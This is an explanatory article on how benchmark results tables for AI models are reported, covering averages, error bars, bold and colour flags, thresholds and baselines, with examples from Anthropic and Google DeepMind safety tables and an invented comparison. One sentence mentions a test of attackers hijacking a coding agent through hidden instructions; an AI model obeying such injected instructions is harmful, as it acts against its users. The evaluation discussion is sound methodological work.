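# How benchmark result tables are reported: bold scores, colour flags, thresholds and averages over unlike tasks

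## What is in a benchmark results table?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks measure ability, for instance in mathematics or programming, while others measure conduct, such as whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. A model may answer thousands of questions, so researchers summarise the results in a table. The table usually has a row for each model and a column for each test, or the reverse, and often includes an average. Bold type, underlining or colour usually highlights the important numbers. Such tables appear in research papers, on public leaderboards that rank competing models, and in system cards, which are the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with a new model.

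Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a small and fairly typical one:

| Model | Harmless response rate: Claude.ai | Harmless response rate: API, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 94.67% (± 0.73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 96.34% (± 0.16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 96.67% (± 0.15%) |
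| Claude Fable 5 | 99.54% (± 0.07%) | 96.94% (± 0.21%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 97.09% (± 0.20%) |

An item is one question, prompt or task on which a model is scored. Here every item is a request for something harmful. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, and each policy area or language is a category (sometimes called a "subtask"). The score is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. This score depends on the grader, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. For example, a response that discouraged drug use could still count against the model if it contained too much procedural detail.

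Higher is better in this table, but lower is better in its companion, where Anthropic reports the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable prompts that the model refused. Readers need both tables because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless.

The two columns show the same models under different conditions. "API" means direct access for programmers, here without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chat service, which has one. Fable 5.1 scores almost five percentage points higher on Claude.ai. Mythos 5 has a blank cell in that column because Anthropic does not offer it on Claude.ai. Anthropic notes in the caption that the older models' results differ from those in earlier system cards because it has since updated the evaluation. Readers can therefore compare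 rows within this table but should not compare them with rows from last year's card.

### The average

Anthropic heads both columns "overall", and there are two common ways to turn several categories into one overall number. The micro average is the mean over all items, so large categories count for more. The macro average is the mean of the category scores, so each category counts the same whatever its size. With $K$ categories, where category $k$ has $n_k$ items and score $s_k$:

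$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k$$

The same choice comes up in older kinds of machine learning. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* contrasts plain accuracy, which weights every item equally and so lets large classes dominate, with balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

Macro and micro averages are equal when every category has the same number of items. In an earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% and a separate rate for each of the seven languages. The plain mean of those seven rates is also 97.84%, so the overall rate could equally be a macro average over languages or a micro average with the same number of prompts in each language.

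With categories of unequal size, the two averages can disagree even about which model is better. The following example is invented. A developer scores an old model, A, and a new one, B, on harmful prompts in five categories, and records the harmless response rate:

| Category | Prompts | Model A (old) | Model B (new) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 400 | 99% | 99.5% | +0.5 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 98% | 98.5% | +0.5 |
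| Weapons | 200 | 99% | 99.5% | +0.5 |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 95% | 98% | +3.0 |
| Drugs | 200 | 96% | 80% | −16.0 |
| Micro average | 2,000 | 96.6% | 96.7% | +0.1 |
| Macro average | | 97.4% | 95.1% | −2.3 |

Model A gave harmless responses to 1,932 of the 2,000 prompts and model B to 1,934, so their micro averages are 96.6% and 96.7%. Each model's macro average is the mean of its five category percentages. B has the higher score in four of the five categories and in the micro average, but it failed on 40 of the 200 drug prompts, five times as many as A's 8.

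A single average column became customary with the multi-task benchmarks of the late 2010s, especially GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing tests of English, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting paraphrases, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by the macro average of the task scores. Their results table puts "Avg" directly after the model's name, before any task. The test sets ranged from 146 items to about 391,000, and the largest, made up of question pairs from the website Quora, held some 92% of all the items, so a micro average would have depended almost entirely on the Quora score. Another 2018 benchmark, decaNLP, summed ten task scores into a "decaScore" with a maximum of 1,000, which ranks systems exactly as the mean would, according to *Multi-task learning for natural language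 processing in the 2020s* (2020). Within little more than a year, models had passed the estimate of human performance on GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, introduced a harder successor and kept the single average, weighting every task equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. Researchers came to use the two benchmarks as a general marker of progress in language processing, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). By then there were similar suites for computer vision and other fields, and Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, called averaging the most common way to aggregate their scores.

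### The figure after the plus-or-minus sign

A different set of prompts on the same subjects would have given Fable 5.1 a slightly different score from 94.67%. The "± 0.73%" is there to indicate how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the reasoning this way: suppose that the items in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items that somebody could have written. The printed score is then an estimate of the model's mean score over that whole population, and the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For $n$ independent items with scores $s_i$ and mean $\bar{s}$:

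$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

When every item is simply a pass (1) or a fail (0), this shrinks to something a reader can work out on a phone:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from $\bar{s} - 1.96 \times SE$ to $\bar{s} + 1.96 \times SE$. The multiplier is 1.96 because the mean of many independent scores approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Over repeated samples, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true value, so the 95% describes the method rather than any one interval.

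In the invented table, model B's score of 80% on 200 drug prompts has a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Model A's 96% has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 93.3% to 98.7%. The micro averages use ten times as many prompts, so their standard errors are only about 0.4 points. Because the standard error depends on the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as many items. Miller therefore suggests printing the number of items in the table, with the standard error in brackets under each score. In his example, which uses fictional models, a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions has standard errors of 0.7 points, and a programming benchmark of 164 questions has standard errors of 3 points or more.

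The formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well get several questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller computed a standard error for DROP of 0.44 with the plain formula and 1.34, three times as much, with one that allows for the grouping. Translated questions are also not independent. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and allowing for the grouping almost doubled the standard error.

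The pass-or-fail formula also gives a standard error of zero for any score of exactly 0% or 100%, even though those scores are still uncertain. A model that fails on 1% of some kind of prompt will get through 200 independent prompts without a failure about 13% of the time. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports several scores of exactly 0% or 100%, including an over-refusal rate of 0% on the API, and gives no interval for them.

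The "±" in a results table can mean one standard error or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which is nearly twice as large. Anthropic does not specify which in the caption. If the 0.73 for Fable 5.1 is a half-width, the 95% interval is 93.94% to 95.40%. If it is a standard error, the interval is about 93.2% to 96.1%. Opus 5, at 96.34%, lies above both ranges, so the ambiguity matters little here, but it would matter if the scores were closer. The "±" can also mean the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual results and not the error in their mean. Under the author checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, authors should make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and explain how they calculated it. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces the checklist's wording.

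More detailed tables also tend to leave out error bars. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an overall rate of 97.84% (± 0.12%) but omitted error bars from the table by language, where they matter more because each score is based on fewer prompts.

### Changes from a baseline, and the marks

Readers often care more about how a score has changed than about the score itself. The baseline is the model or system used for comparison, typically the developer's previous release. A regression is a result worse than the baseline's. In the invented table, model A is the baseline, and the drugs row shows a regression of 16 percentage points. "Points" is clearer than "%" here because "a fall of 16%" could also mean a fall of 16% of model A's score of 96.

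A change has a standard error of its own. If two models answered separate sets of items, it is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

which for the drugs row comes to 3.15 points, and so to a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 10 to 22 points. If both models answered the same items, as they normally do, the analyst can subtract item by item and compute the standard error of those differences. Miller recommends this wherever possible. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the chance error cancels. In his fictional mathematics comparison each score has a standard error of 0.7 points; the formula above would give the difference an error of 1.0, and pairing brings it down to 0.7.

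Some developers report only the change in a score, without the scores themselves. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists text safety as "+0.10%" compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. That could mean a rise from 99.8% to 99.9% or from 60.0% to 60.1%. Google DeepMind prints improvements in green and regressions in red.

A flag is any mark showing that a number or a change deserves attention, such as colour, bold, underlining, or the asterisks and daggers that some authors attach to particular results. Every flag follows a flagging threshold, a rule for how large or how certain a difference must be to get the mark. The rule may be as simple as "highest number in the column". Anthropic uses bold for the best score and underlining for the second best, and states this under each table. On Claude.ai, for example, Fable 5 is in bold at 99.54% and Fable 5.1 is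 underlined at 99.53%.

Other papers do not explain their marks, and the same mark can change meaning within a few pages. In their table of GLUE's tasks, Wang and colleagues use bold for test sets whose correct answers have never been public. In their results table, they use bold and underlining for scores, and the caption explains neither.

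## What does a bold score claim?

In most results tables, bold type marks only the best number in its column. The best number is not always the highest or lowest. In one of the bias tests in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic counts the number closest to zero as the best, so −0.67 beats −0.73. Applying this rule takes no statistical analysis, and anyone using the same numbers will bold the same cell. The drawback is that, unless there is a tie, only one cell is bolded, however small its lead.

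Most of the safety tables for Mythos Preview compare three models, so bolding the best score and underlining the second-best gives the complete ranking.

A stricter rule is to bold every score that is not significantly worse than the best one. By the most common convention, a gap is significant if equally good models would show one that large by chance less than 5% of the time. Other papers bold only the highest number and use a symbol for the statistics. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines and Evaluation* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) bolds the highest mean and adds an asterisk to every result that does not differ significantly from it. Elsewhere an asterisk usually marks a significant difference, so readers have to check the caption to know which meaning applies.

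The organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, group systems into clusters so that every system in a cluster is significantly better than every system in the clusters below. Several systems can therefore be joint winners. Similarly, when Ritzert (2026) counts which kinds of model lead on the most datasets in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, he splits the credit for a dataset equally among the methods that tie for the best score.

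The choice of rule can change which model seems to have won. Here are the first rule and the stricter one applied to the invented comparison of models A and B, with a gap counted as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors:

| Category | Model A (old) | Model B (new) | Standard error of the change, in points | Bold if highest | Bold if not significantly worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
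| Hate | 99% | 99.5% | 0.6 | B | A and B |
| Self-harm | 98% | 98.5% | 1.3 | B | A and B |
| Weapons | 99% | 99.5% | 0.9 | B | A and B |
| Fraud | 95% | 98% | 0.8 | B | B |
| Drugs | 96% | 80% | 3.2 | A | A |
| Micro average | 96.6% | 96.7% | 0.6 | B | A and B |
| Macro average | 97.4% | 95.1% | 0.7 | A | A |

Under the first rule, B has five of the seven bold scores and looks like the better model. Under the second, B has the only bold score for fraud, while A has the only bold score for drugs and for the macro average. B's lead on weapons is one prompt, because A failed on two of the 200 and B on one. The standard errors in the table treat the two models' prompts as separate samples. Pairing the prompts would reduce the standard errors, but even the most favourable pairing would not show which model is better in the four rows where both scores are bold.

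Neither rule shows how large a gap is. Under the highest-score rule, A's 16-point lead on drugs and B's half-point lead on weapons get the same bold type.

The stricter rule also makes erratic results hard to distinguish from the best. In one task in Formanek and colleagues' tables, several agents jointly control a simulated walking robot, and the best method had a mean score of 2,055. A method with a mean of 1,042 and a standard deviation of 2,022 got an asterisk, because its results varied so much that the test could not separate it from the best method. Another method had a higher mean of 1,318 but a standard deviation of only 286, and got no asterisk. A reader who took the asterisk to mean "about as good as the best" would wrongly prefer the method with the lower mean.

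### Anthropic's captions

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026 and bolds the best score in most of its safety tables. The child-safety table compares the model with two earlier ones:

| Measure | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless response rate | 99.87% (± 0.08%) | 99.95% (± 0.07%) | 99.86% (± 0.12%) |
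| Single acceptable requests: over-refusal rate | 0.04% (± 0.04%) | 0.45% (± 0.23%) | 0.67% (± 0.28%) |
| Longer conversations: appropriate response rate | 98% (± 2%) | 96% (± 3%) | 98% (± 2%) |

Under the caption's rule, Sonnet 4.6's score for harmful requests is in bold and Mythos Preview's is underlined. Opus 4.6 scores one hundredth of a point lower than Mythos Preview, and its score is unmarked. But below the table, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as similar to both earlier models, within the margin of error, on harmful requests and in longer conversations. It claims an improvement only on over-refusal.

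For harmful requests, that reading is right whichever meaning the "±" has. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview is 0.08 points, and its margin is about 0.11 if each figure is the half-width of a 95% interval, or about 0.21 if each is one standard error. In the over-refusal results, Mythos Preview refused 0.41 points less often than Sonnet 4.6. This improvement is significant only if Anthropic's figures are half-widths, because the margin is then 0.23 points, compared with 0.46 if they are standard errors.

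In the table on suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview has the best score for both single risky requests and longer conversations, but its lead on single requests is much smaller. There it scores 99.58% and Sonnet 4.6 scores 99.48%, a difference Anthropic puts within the margin of error. In longer conversations, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 76% and Opus 4.6 64%. Anthropic calls the improvement on Opus 4.6 statistically significant. It makes no such claim about the lead over Sonnet 4.6, although readers who see a bold score are most likely to compare it with the runner-up's.

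Under some of the later tables, including those on political bias and the misuse of AI agents, Anthropic notes that the bold and underlining do not account for the margin of error. These tables have no error bars, so readers can't tell how wide the margin is. The tables with error bars, such as the one on child safety, lack the warning. The margin can be wide. In a test of whether models refuse harmful tasks on a computer, Mythos Preview scored 93.75% and Opus 4.6 scored 87.05%, a lead of almost seven points that Anthropic still describes as within the margin of error.

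Bold is also of little use when most scores are perfect. Anthropic measured how often attackers could hijack a coding agent with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. When attackers had one attempt and the agent had no extra safeguards, four of the six entries tied for the best score, 0.0%.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Even when the bold model really is the best, its score is probably an overestimate, because choosing the highest score favours models that the sample of items happened to suit as well as models that are good.

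Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculated the size of this effect for repeated training runs of a single model. The same mathematics applies to a column of different models. Suppose that $n$ models are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of $\sigma$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that any one model scores $x$ or less, and $f(x)$ the corresponding density. The top score is $x$ or less only if all $n$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^n$. Differentiating this gives the density of the top score, and its expected value is

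$$E[\text{top score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n f(x) F(x)^{n-1}\, dx = \mu + c_n \sigma$$

The constant $c_n$ depends only on the number of models. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred.

Suppose ten models would each respond harmlessly to 96% of all possible drug prompts, and each is tested on 200. The standard error of each score is 1.4 points, so the highest of the ten scores would be expected to be about 98% and the lowest about 94%. The table would show the 98% in bold, and readers would see a four-point spread between models with the same true rate. On a fresh set of prompts, the bolded model's expected score would be 96%.

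In practice the effect is often smaller, because models usually answer the same items. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together, without favouring any one model. If the scores have correlation $r$, the expected excess is $\sqrt{1-r}\;c_n\sigma$. In Miller's fictional mathematics comparison, the gain from pairing implies a correlation of about 0.5. The best of ten equal models would then score about 1.1 standard errors too high. The excess also shrinks if one model is far better than the others, since it would come first without any luck.

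Bajgar and colleagues were mainly concerned with luck in training. Two training runs of the same design give different results because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. Researchers often train a model many times and report only the best run, usually without stating the number of runs. A team that can do a hundred runs has an advantage over a team that can do only five, even if their designs are equally good.

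Careful researchers choose the best run on one set of data, the validation set, and report its score on another, the test set. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, and test scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{test}}$, the expected test score of the chosen run is

$$\mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,c_n$$

In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between validation and test scores was almost zero, so choosing the best run on the validation set was hardly better than choosing at random. They still consider the best score useful, for example to a company that trains ten copies of a model, deploys the best one and wants to know how good it is likely to be. They therefore propose that papers report the expected best of a stated number of runs, estimated from a larger number of runs.

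The number of attempts can differ greatly between the methods in one table. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class to give a classifier more of them to learn from. It describes a paper in which the new method was selected from 294 configurations and plain SMOTE from two. If all the configurations were equally good and independent, luck alone would put the new method about 2.9 standard deviations above its true level, and SMOTE about 0.6. Configurations of one method tend to give similar results, so the advantage from luck was probably much smaller, but it would still have favoured the new method.

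### How common unsupported bolding is

Statistical support was rare in deep learning a decade ago. Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, a large conference in the field, for statistical terms. Of these papers, 174 had a section heading containing "experiment", but only 11 mentioned hypothesis tests and only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval". They acknowledge that a word search is a crude method. They also looked at more than ten papers that had reported results on the Children's Book Test, a well-known test of reading comprehension, and found that none used a statistical test or a confidence interval.

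In a more detailed review, Intharah and colleagues examined the experimental design of 71 studies. AI agents extracted the information under written rules, and each step was checked separately. The best value was in bold in 42 of the studies, but only 24 gave standard deviations, so at least 18 must have used bold without showing how much the results varied between runs.

Intharah and colleagues found significance tests somewhere in 52 of the 71 studies, and the share without one fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. But in 35 studies the authors had chosen the settings of their own method, or the amount of artificial data, by looking at results on the evaluation data, which gives their method an advantage that a significance test on the same data does not remove.

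Of these studies, 69 propose a new method, and 68 of those report it as the best overall, though 41 of them state some exception. A method that leads in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it. Kovács, an independent researcher, ran 85 such methods on 104 datasets. The ten best had mean scores between 0.901 and 0.904 on a common measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. Intharah and colleagues chose mainly influential papers, so their percentages may not hold for the whole field, let alone for the rest of machine learning.

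Formanek and colleagues asked a more direct question, which was how many published wins would survive a test. Their field is offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several cooperating agents learn from recordings of past behaviour and cannot practise. They took the means and standard deviations from published tables and ran t-tests at the 5% level, counting the datasets on which a paper's proposed method was significantly better than every competitor:

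| Proposed method | Datasets in the table | Datasets where it was significantly ahead of all others |
|---|---|---|
| OMIGA | 24 | 3 |
| OMAR | 12 | 2 |
| CFCQL | 32 | 10 |

That makes 15 out of 68. In the OMIGA table, a competing method was statistically indistinguishable from the best on 18 of the 24 datasets. These counts do not prove that the methods were equally good, because all three papers report only five training runs per method, and a test on five runs will miss many real differences. But Formanek and colleagues also trained some simple baselines of their own, ten times each, on the datasets they could obtain from earlier papers. The baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of the 47 datasets.

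A bold score depends on the other scores in the table. Authors normally run the competing methods themselves, and they have less reason to tune those methods well than their own. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph machine learning, in which models learn from networks such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a score significantly worse than one already published elsewhere for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, replacing the printed score with the best published one would have closed at least half of the method's gap to the best result known for any method. A new method can therefore get the bold score by beating a competitor that would have scored much higher if someone else had run it.

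Ritzert's percentages are rough because two papers may use the same name for somewhat different versions of a method, and because he treated any difference between scores as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. He also found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

The best available survey of language model benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks from the research literature, which found that statistical testing was rare. It covered mainly academic work, so it may leave out benchmarks that AI companies develop and release without peer review.

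### A claim or a reading aid?

Bold type can be defended as merely a visual aid. It lets a reader quickly find the best of eight methods in each row of a table covering 32 datasets, and an author who defines bold as "highest score" makes no claim about significance. This defence is reasonable for Anthropic's child-safety table, where the caption defines the marks and the verdict in the accompanying text is more cautious. It would be more convincing if the warning about the margin of error appeared under every table.

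That defence is weaker for research papers that use the highest score itself as evidence. Formanek and colleagues found that researchers in their field often claimed the best performance to date only because their method had the highest mean on the most tasks. Such a claim is based on a count of bold cells, so a reader who discounts the bold type has little other evidence for it.

Researchers who use machine learning to find new drugs have made similar complaints. Their datasets are often small, so scores can change a lot with the choice of test molecules. The author of a post on the research blog Blopig criticises tables with too many models, unrelated tasks side by side and "erratic bold text". The post also cites Pat Walters, a researcher in the field, on the lack of statistical tests. Its author objects that the leaderboards of Therapeutic Data Commons, a collection of drug-discovery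 benchmarks, do not show whether differences are significant, or whether an entry is one model or several combined. A bold score there could be due to a better design, more training data or chance.

The post recommends graphs instead of tables where possible, with a confidence interval around each mean. For comparing several methods, it recommends a grid with a coloured cell for the difference between each pair, an idea from guidelines that Ash and colleagues published in 2024. The grid avoids naming a single winner, but it takes up space, since ten methods make 45 pairs.

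The worked example in the post also shows how easily a statistical test can go wrong. The author compared three ways of describing molecules to a model, using a dataset of only 194 molecules. He or she split the dataset into training and test sets in 500 different ways, which gave 500 scores for each description. A paired t-test between two of the descriptions gave a p-value of about $10^{-106}$. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two descriptions were equally good. But the test assumes that the 500 scores are independent, and they all come from the same 194 molecules, so it greatly overstates the certainty of the result.

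## What does a coloured cell tell the reader?

Bold type marks good scores, but colour can also mark bad ones. Some authors colour by sign, with green for any improvement on the baseline and red for any regression. Others colour by size, giving larger changes or higher scores a deeper shade, which turns the table into a heat map. Still others colour by threshold, colouring a cell only if the change passes some test.

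The table below applies each method to the invented comparison of models A and B. In the size column, the largest change has the deepest colour and the others are shaded in proportion to it. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, the same as the one used earlier for bold type.

| Category | Change, in points | By sign | By size | By threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | +0.5 | green | green, 3% of full depth | plain |
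| Self-harm | +0.5 | green | green, 3% | plain |
| Weapons | +0.5 | green | green, 3% | plain |
| Fraud | +3.0 | green | green, 19% | green |
| Drugs | −16.0 | red | red, 100% | red |

Colouring by sign gives four green cells and one red, so B looks like a clear improvement at a glance. The one-prompt gain on weapons is the same green as the 3-point gain on fraud, and a 0.1-point fall on drugs would have been the same red as the actual 16-point fall. But with this method an author can't hide a small regression by choosing a generous threshold.

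Colouring cells by the size of the change rightly draws the eye to drugs. But the shade doesn't reflect the number of prompts, so a 3-point change measured on 100 prompts looks the same as one measured on 10,000. The gain on fraud is also pale, although it is well outside the margin of error.

A threshold may mislead readers into thinking that a plain cell means nothing changed. Suppose A had scored 98% on self-harm and B had scored 96%. B would have failed on eight prompts and A on four, but the cell would stay plain, because with 200 prompts a change has to exceed about 3.3 points to pass the test.

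### The range of the scale

An author who makes a heat map of the scores themselves has to decide what range the colours cover. A common method gives each score $s$ a position between 0 (deepest red) and 1 (deepest green):

$$\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum can come from the whole table or from the score's own column. The invented scores, with a column for each model, then get these positions:

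| Category | A's score | B's score | A, whole table | B, whole table | A, by column | B, by column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99% | 99.5% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-harm | 98% | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Weapons | 99% | 99.5% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fraud | 95% | 98% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Drugs | 96% | 80% | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A's 95% on fraud is fairly green on the whole-table scale but deepest red when each column is scaled separately. B's 80% on drugs is then the same red, because each is the lowest score in its column. But on the whole-table scale, one very low score uses up most of the colour range. If B had scored 96% on drugs, A's unchanged 95% on fraud would have been the lowest score in the table, and its cell would have been deepest red instead of green.

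Scaling colours by row is the most misleading choice when there are only two models. Every row then has one cell in the deepest green and one in the deepest red, whether the scores differ by 16 points or half a point.

A table of unlike tests still needs a separate colour scale for each test. The capability table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card, contains percentages, prices in dollars, and Elo ratings from 965 to 1,607, which rank models by head-to-head comparison. On a single scale, the Elo ratings would be green and nearly everything else red. The prices would also need a reversed scale, since a lower price is better.

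### Which direction is better?

Developers can report the drugs result in the invented table as a harmless response rate that falls from 96% to 80%, or as a harmful response rate that rises from 4% to 20%. The first change is −16 points and the second is +16, so a rule that colours every increase green would make the worst result in the table green if it were reported as a harmful response rate. Authors who colour by sign therefore have to decide which direction is better in each row and tell readers what they decided.

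Google DeepMind left most of this unstated in the content-safety table for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February 2026. The legend explains green and red but not which direction counts as an improvement. In the version below, the first two columns come from the card, and the last two are inferences except in the row for tone, where a footnote gives the direction:

| Evaluation | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro, as printed | Better when | Colour under the legend |
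|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | +0.10% (non-egregious) | lower | red |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% (non-egregious) | lower | red |
| Image to text safety | −0.33% | lower | green |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% | higher | green |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% | lower | green |

The "+0.10%" on safety for Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost certainly a rise in the violation rate, for example from 0.2% to 0.3%, though a reader could easily take it for a small gain. It is labelled "non-egregious", which makes sense only for a loss. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), the label likewise appears beside increases on the safety and refusal rows, and never beside a decrease. In the table in Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), an increase on safety means more policy violations.

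The changes are also very small. A change of 0.02 points is one response in 5,000. If 1% of responses violated policy and each model answered its own set of prompts, each set would need about 76,000 prompts for a change of 0.10 points to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Fewer would be needed if both models answered the same prompts. Google DeepMind doesn't report the number of prompts, a margin of error or a threshold for the colours, and it notes that it expects variation in these automated results. Some of the five colours may well be due to chance alone.

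In the accompanying text, Google DeepMind claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor on safety and tone. On the reading above, two of the three safety rows got worse, though the mean of the three changes is an improvement of 0.04 points. Two sentences after making that claim, Google DeepMind describes the safety results as consistent with the earlier model's, which fits the numbers better. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the safety results "a wash" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

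To deal with the noise, Google DeepMind's staff manually review the flagged responses for dangerous material. They concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is useful information that a colour cannot give. But a review of flagged responses can find only the grader's false alarms, not the violations that the grader missed. Every Gemini card discussed here from November 2025 to September 2026 also repeats the same sentence about the review, without counts, whether the largest safety loss was 0.11 points or 5.4.

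### When the red cells are large

The same colours marked much larger regressions in 2025. In April, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on prompts with images. When Google DeepMind updated the card for the general release in June, the increases were 8.7 and 12.9 points. Under the legend, a rise of 12.9 points gets the same red as the rise of 0.10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both have the label "non-egregious".

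The June results also show why a plus sign can't replace the colour. All five changes for the general release are increases, but the three on safety are regressions and the two on tone and following instructions are improvements. So image safety, at +12.9%, should be red, and tone, at +12.7%, should be green.

Google DeepMind attributes the pattern partly to deliberately training the new models to refuse less, so that they engaged with prompts earlier models may have refused wrongly. According to its manual review, the real losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. Separate tests by evaluators outside the development team found content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the card has no figures from those tests, so readers can't check how similar. The explanation is plausible,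 but readers have to decide how much it should reassure them about the large red cell.

### The choice of baseline

A colour based on change depends on the older model's score as much as on the new one's. The June card compares the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Google DeepMind had used the April preview as the baseline, the regression on image safety would have been 3.3 points instead of 12.9.

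Because the baseline is usually the previous release, it moves with every new model. In 2026 Google DeepMind published cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Gemini 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, four successive versions of one of its cheaper models. Lower is better in both columns of changes below:

| Model | Baseline | Multilingual safety, in points | Unjustified refusals, in points |
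|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) | Gemini 3 Flash | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | +5.4 | +1.1 |
| Sum of the changes | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | +3.0 |

The multilingual safety cell for Gemini 3.8 Flash should be red when the comparison is with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but would probably be green if it were with Gemini 3 Flash. On unjustified refusals, four small regressions add up to about 3 points, though no single card shows a change larger than 1.1. These sums are only a rough guide, because Google DeepMind revises its evaluations and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable. Readers therefore cannot reliably detect a slow drift across releases unless the developer reruns an old model on the new tests.

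The verdicts add to the confusion by describing changes of similar size differently. Google DeepMind wrote that the new model outperformed the old one when the multilingual violation rate fell by 5.45 points, but that performance had "regressed slightly" when the rate rose by 5.4 points two releases later. The footnotes on tone in the last two cards also give Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline, although the column headings name the immediately preceding model.

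### Readers who can't see the colours

Red and green are a poor pair because the most common forms of colour blindness make them hard to tell apart. Red-green colour blindness is usually estimated to affect about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent, with lower rates in many other populations.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the World Wide Web Consortium's main accessibility standard for web content, require that colour not be the only visual means of conveying information. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* explains this requirement, success criterion 1.4.1, which belongs to the most basic of the standard's three levels. DAISY's *Use of color*, a guide to accessible publishing, lists tables among the things the criterion covers.

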